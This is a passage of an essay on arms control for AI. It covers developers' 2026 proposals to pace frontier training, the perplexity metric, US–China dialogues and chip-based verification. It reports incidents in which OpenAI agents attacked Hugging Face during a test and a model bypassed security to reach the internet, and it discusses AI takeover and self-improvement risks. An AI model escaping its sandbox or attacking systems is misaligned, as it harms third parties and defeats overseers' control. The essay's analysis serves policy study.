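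Governments most need AI researchers' help with verification. Two drones with identical hardware may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval, and an update could change that minutes after inspectors leave. Satellites, which made the Cold War missile treaties possible, would not detect the difference.

Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed a partial solution in 2013, in a paper for the robot arms-control committee. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. It would also compute a short digital fingerprint of the record and deposit it with an international body. Nobody could reconstruct the record from the fingerprint. If another state later alleged an illegal attack, inspectors could ask for that one record and compute its fingerprint again. If the record had been altered, the new fingerprint would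 not match the deposited one.

The method would partly meet Coe and Vaynman's two requirements, since it could expose cheating without revealing all of an army's operations to its rivals. But a government could leave an attack out of the records, and inspectors would need other evidence to notice the omission.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends developing secure and affordable inspection methods before governments want to use them, and starting with a modest system that they can expand. It mainly covers AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. A drone may need only one small chip, so researchers would have to find different methods for drones.

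Even a perfect record would show only that somebody had pressed a button. Researchers could measure how often operators notice a wrong target when they have five seconds to decide or are supervising twenty drones at once. Negotiators would need such results to write a rule on human control that requires more than formal approval of the machine's choice.

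## AI developers and the attempt to limit their own technology

The campaign against autonomous weapons concerns one use of AI, but since 2023 many of the people who build frontier AI have said that the systems themselves may become dangerous because humans could lose control of them. In 2026 some of these developers began to slow their own work and asked governments to make their competitors do the same.

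### From Hinton's resignation to "Pacing the Frontier"

In March 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did so. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make these systems possible, left Google to speak freely about the danger. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, and their companies continued to develop AI systems.

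Some researchers who objected to how one company worked moved to another. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, saying that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic. Unlike Joseph Rotblat, who changed fields when he left Los Alamos, Leike kept working on AI, since he objected only to how OpenAI was building it.

In October 2025 Hinton and many others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed.

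More insiders supported a milder request in July 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. The signatures showed people who might act together that others were willing, which they needed to know first.

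The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The physicists who signed Leo Szilard's petition in 1945 had no such support from the head of their project. Nobel laureates also issued a declaration at the Vatican that July. The employees' letter is better evidence of what people with access to unreleased systems believe, though the laureates may impress the public more.

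### What Amodei would limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own successors. The other was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months.

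The attack focused attention on the issue, but like the Cuban Missile Crisis, it mainly added urgency to existing proposals. In June, Amodei had already asked for mandatory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is Collingridge's dilemma from a developer's point of view. Amodei may be right about what researchers could have learned, but a pause then would also have cost the companies much less revenue than a later one.

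On 30 November 2026 he proposed five principles for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

- Companies would assess the risks of a model before they trained it or used it internally, not only before they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with much the same access as employees.
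- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.
- Companies could not go beyond certain levels of capability unless their safeguards had improved to match.

The government would enforce these rules. It could block the training or use of a model under certain conditions, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey these rules.

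Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fails on measurement, which is part of why it is useful. Engineers can measure how fast neutrons are multiplying in a reactor, but there is no agreed measure of how fast AI is improving itself.

### How OpenAI would measure progress

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei. They wrote that society must limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, they reasoned that even a system that tries to follow instructions could become uncontrollable if people can no longer understand its decisions. Companies would therefore need stronger safeguards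 before their systems crossed each capability threshold.

OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a way to track progress eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that all developers compare their models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model divides text into short pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its perplexity over *N* tokens is:

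perplexity = 2^*H*, where *H* = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log₂(probability given to each actual token)

Better models have lower perplexity. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in eight, *H* is 3 and the perplexity is 8, the same uncertainty as in guessing the roll of an eight-sided die.

Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements even though they would show competitors where the company stood. This makes the proposal more credible, but perplexity would be hard to use as a legal limit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of the improvement between them came from later stages of training, so a limit on perplexity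 would not have captured it.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total uncertainty of 2,000 bits. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens averages 2 bits per token and has a perplexity of 4, while one that divides it into 800 tokens averages 2.5 bits and has a perplexity of about 5.7. Measuring uncertainty per character would solve this problem, but not the first one.

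Altman and Brockman did not say who would enforce their limits, though in 2023 they had suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. They made that proposal with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. They also said the public should decide the limits democratically, according to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*.

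### The pauses so far

Both companies have slowed down, but by less than their proposals would require.

| Proposal | What the company has done |
|---|---|
| Amodei: a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build later ones | Anthropic will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
| Amodei: evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators |
| Amodei: no further progress unless safeguards keep up | Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January |
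| Altman and Brockman: safeguards before each new threshold | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after one bypassed security to reach the internet |

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company moved staff to security work during the training delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was too slow. But Anthropic had released two frontier models earlier in November. The Bulgarian outlet Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that both companies said they meant to slow their work, not stop it.

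The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, while six of the 60- to 90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law would add about 12 to 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these assumptions, his proposed law might provide roughly the time he wants, but his company's own rule would fall far short.

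Even these figures probably overstate the delay. A wait delays progress by its full length only if the company would otherwise have used the new model immediately and researchers achieve nothing with the old one in the meantime. Safety research is also exempt, and it can be hard to separate from research that makes models more capable.

### What differs from 1945

Szilard and Bohr tried to influence a government project, whereas Amodei and Altman run the companies that build the technology and can postpone a training run themselves. Burja and Lerangis concluded from the history of the bomb that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions, so they might have expected this control to solve the problem.

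Competition discourages AI companies from pausing development on their own. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he calls a six-week delay "very substantial". Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that pauses alone may fall behind and then have less influence over the others.

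Amodei argues that a careful company can also lead its rivals to be more careful. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then often become interested in it. He acknowledges that this works best for a company in the lead and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Like a weapons scientist who stays in her job to make a design safer, he has reasons to overestimate his influence.

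Shareholders are another new constraint. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, after repeatedly warning investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. Employees often own shares too, whereas the scientists of the Manhattan Project owned no part of it. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI stopped requiring the promise after journalists reported it.

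The benefits of AI are also much more widely spread than those of the bomb. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, and Amodei hopes that better ones will cure most major diseases within a decade. Delaying the atomic bomb would not have denied any patient a treatment. A developer deciding whether to slow down has to weigh a possible catastrophe against benefits that might also save many lives.

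### The critics and the replies to them

Some critics think the danger is imaginary. In November 2026 Alexander Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control of superintelligent machines. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," and said the real danger was the people who control the software. In the incidents of 2026, agents did harm nobody had asked for, which shows that AI can escape its developers' control without being superintelligent. The incidents do not refute Prescod-Weinstein, because they do not show that AI is about to surpass humans at everything.

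Warnings can also benefit the companies, because a product that might end civilisation sounds very powerful. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. A one-day change proves little, but it suggests that investors did not expect the delay to be costly. But Hinton had already left Google when he began to warn the public, and Amodei's proposed law would restrict his own company. A warning can also be true even if a company benefits from it. CFCs did destroy ozone, although DuPont eventually gained from the rules on them.

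Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says such rules would let established companies shut out competitors that cannot afford large legal teams. He also says Amodei worries a lot about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. The point about competitors is weaker if the rules cover only frontier models, which few small companies can afford to train. It would become stronger if training costs fell but the thresholds for coverage stayed the same. The point about officials is harder to answer, since a government that can block any model can also use that power to favour its allies.

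Other critics think the proposals are too weak. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Casar's response to Amodei's essay: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." The statistician Will Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while governments negotiate with China. In another Common Dreams report, he complained that Wang had not said whether Meta itself would slow down.

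Amodei replies that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks him to separate these reasons. The argument about authoritarian states counts only against a unilateral pause. Amodei's belief that companies can build AI safely would also count against a universal one, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why he believes it.

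The writer Ruxandra Teslo told a reporter that some people in the AI industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Being Against Handoverism*). If so, a law would help them do what they already think is right. But Congress has not passed one, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have called for legislation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). President Trump could veto any bill they pass.

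### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials now discuss the dangers of AI. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China's statement called the latter an AI dialogue, according to Reuters. The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963, because it can prevent a misunderstanding without limiting what either side builds. The leaders reached an understanding in November that humans should be involved in military decisions, but this also sets no limit on how capable AI may become.

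Neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI development. Trump says strict rules could let China catch up. The Chinese government has promoted international cooperation on AI, but in August 2025 it set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027.

Amodei supports safety talks with China but would also block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to it, and stop people in China from using foreign data centres remotely. He argues that a larger American lead would give companies more time to be careful. Chinese officials could reasonably see this as a plan to slow China down more than the United States. Restricting a rival may also make it less willing to accept limits later.

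Scientists have also held less official talks. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023. Their organisers include Yoshua Bengio in Canada and Andrew Yao in Beijing, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

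As at Pugwash, participants in the dialogues attend as individuals, but some are well placed to reach their governments. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, joined the Beijing statement. The red line on self-improvement came more than two years before Amodei's speed limit, much as American physicists proposed limits on missile defences at Udaipur eight years before the treaty. There is no clear evidence that the Beijing statement influenced Amodei or either government, since AI researchers were already familiar with the danger it described.

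Two differences make the Cold War precedent less encouraging. The physicists at Pugwash were trying to reach governments that owned all the missiles, but most frontier AI belongs to companies, which need not follow their governments' scientific advisers. The physicists also had eight years, and if Amodei is right that AI may soon be able to build its successors, unofficial talks that took that long would finish much too late.

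### How to verify an agreement

Large training runs use thousands of specialised chips, which makes them easier to monitor than most software. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how those chips had been used. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was helping to train. The developer would later give a record of its training run to inspectors, who would check that fingerprints from a random sample of chips matched it. The inspectors could also repeat short parts of the training to see whether the record was genuine.

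Inspectors would need to check only a random sample of chips. If a government secretly used 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden project, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The fingerprints alone would reveal little about the model, so this method might meet Coe and Vaynman's requirement that inspections not give away too many secrets.

The method works only on chips that inspectors know about, so they would also have to find hidden ones. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify limits on large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. Several methods together would be harder to evade than any single one. But engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested much of the equipment, so a treaty signed in 2026 could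 not rely on it.

Counting chips may also become less useful. A researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, observed that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. If so, developers could reach a forbidden capability with fewer chips each year. Once a model exists, anyone who steals it can copy it as a file.

Evaluators inside a company can see things that chip records don't show, such as whether researchers used a new model before the waiting period ended. Amodei therefore calls this access the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compares the evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But according to Mowshowitz, the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem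 between states. Putting Chinese evaluators in an American laboratory, or American evaluators in a Chinese one, would be much harder.

### The nuclear analogy and the conditions for restraint

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics usually object to such comparisons because a nuclear weapon has one narrow purpose, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy and is harder to detect. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases differ, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is true, but it makes nuclear history more useful for ruling out plans than for showing that one will work.

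Several of the works reviewed describe problems that today's proposals have not solved. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and warn that rivals will reject AI proposals that seem designed to do the same. Amodei's proposed export controls invite that response. Boudreaux and colleagues also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing the more complex technologies required much more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. This is a reason to start with incident reports, which reveal less than inspections do.

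Stafford and colleagues modelled a technology race and found that safety work can increase the danger by encouraging competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. Races between closely matched competitors were especially dangerous in the model. American AI companies are closely matched, so a pause will help only if they do not then treat their better safeguards as a reason to speed up again.

Frontier AI shares some of the conditions that helped restraint in earlier cases and some that prevented it. These ratings are rough judgements as of the end of 2026.

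| Condition | Frontier AI | Effect on restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | High, and spread across many tasks | Unfavourable |
| Verifiability | Moderate for large training runs, low for what people do with a finished model | Mixed |
| Number of actors | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Favourable for now |
| Clarity of the line | Low, because nobody has agreed on a measure of capability or self-improvement | Unfavourable |
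| Substitutes | Existing models for most users, but nothing equivalent for those who want the lead | Mixed |
| Prior harm | Slight, though several incidents were public | Mixed |
| Scientists' unity | Many agree that there is a danger, but not on its size or the remedy | Mixed |

The best reason to act early is that there are few frontier developers. The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 also involved few laboratories, but they lost little by waiting. An AI company that paused could lose customers and staff, and its share price could fall.

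A limit on recursive self-improvement may be easier to accept than a general pause. Companies could still sell their existing models and improve them with human researchers, which is much of what they want. If the limit applied to everyone, each company would also lose less ground to the others. Governments might accept it if each would rather forgo recursive self-improvement than let its rival pursue it, which is the same reason they accepted limits on missile defences.

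An equal limit on AI development works only for governments that do not expect to win the race. A government that believes automated research will soon give it a decisive lead has a reason to refuse the limit, and one that believes it is behind may suspect that the limit would keep it there. Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than six to 12 months in most cases. That gap is perhaps small enough to make both governments unsure of winning, but large enough for each to think that it has more to lose from stopping now.
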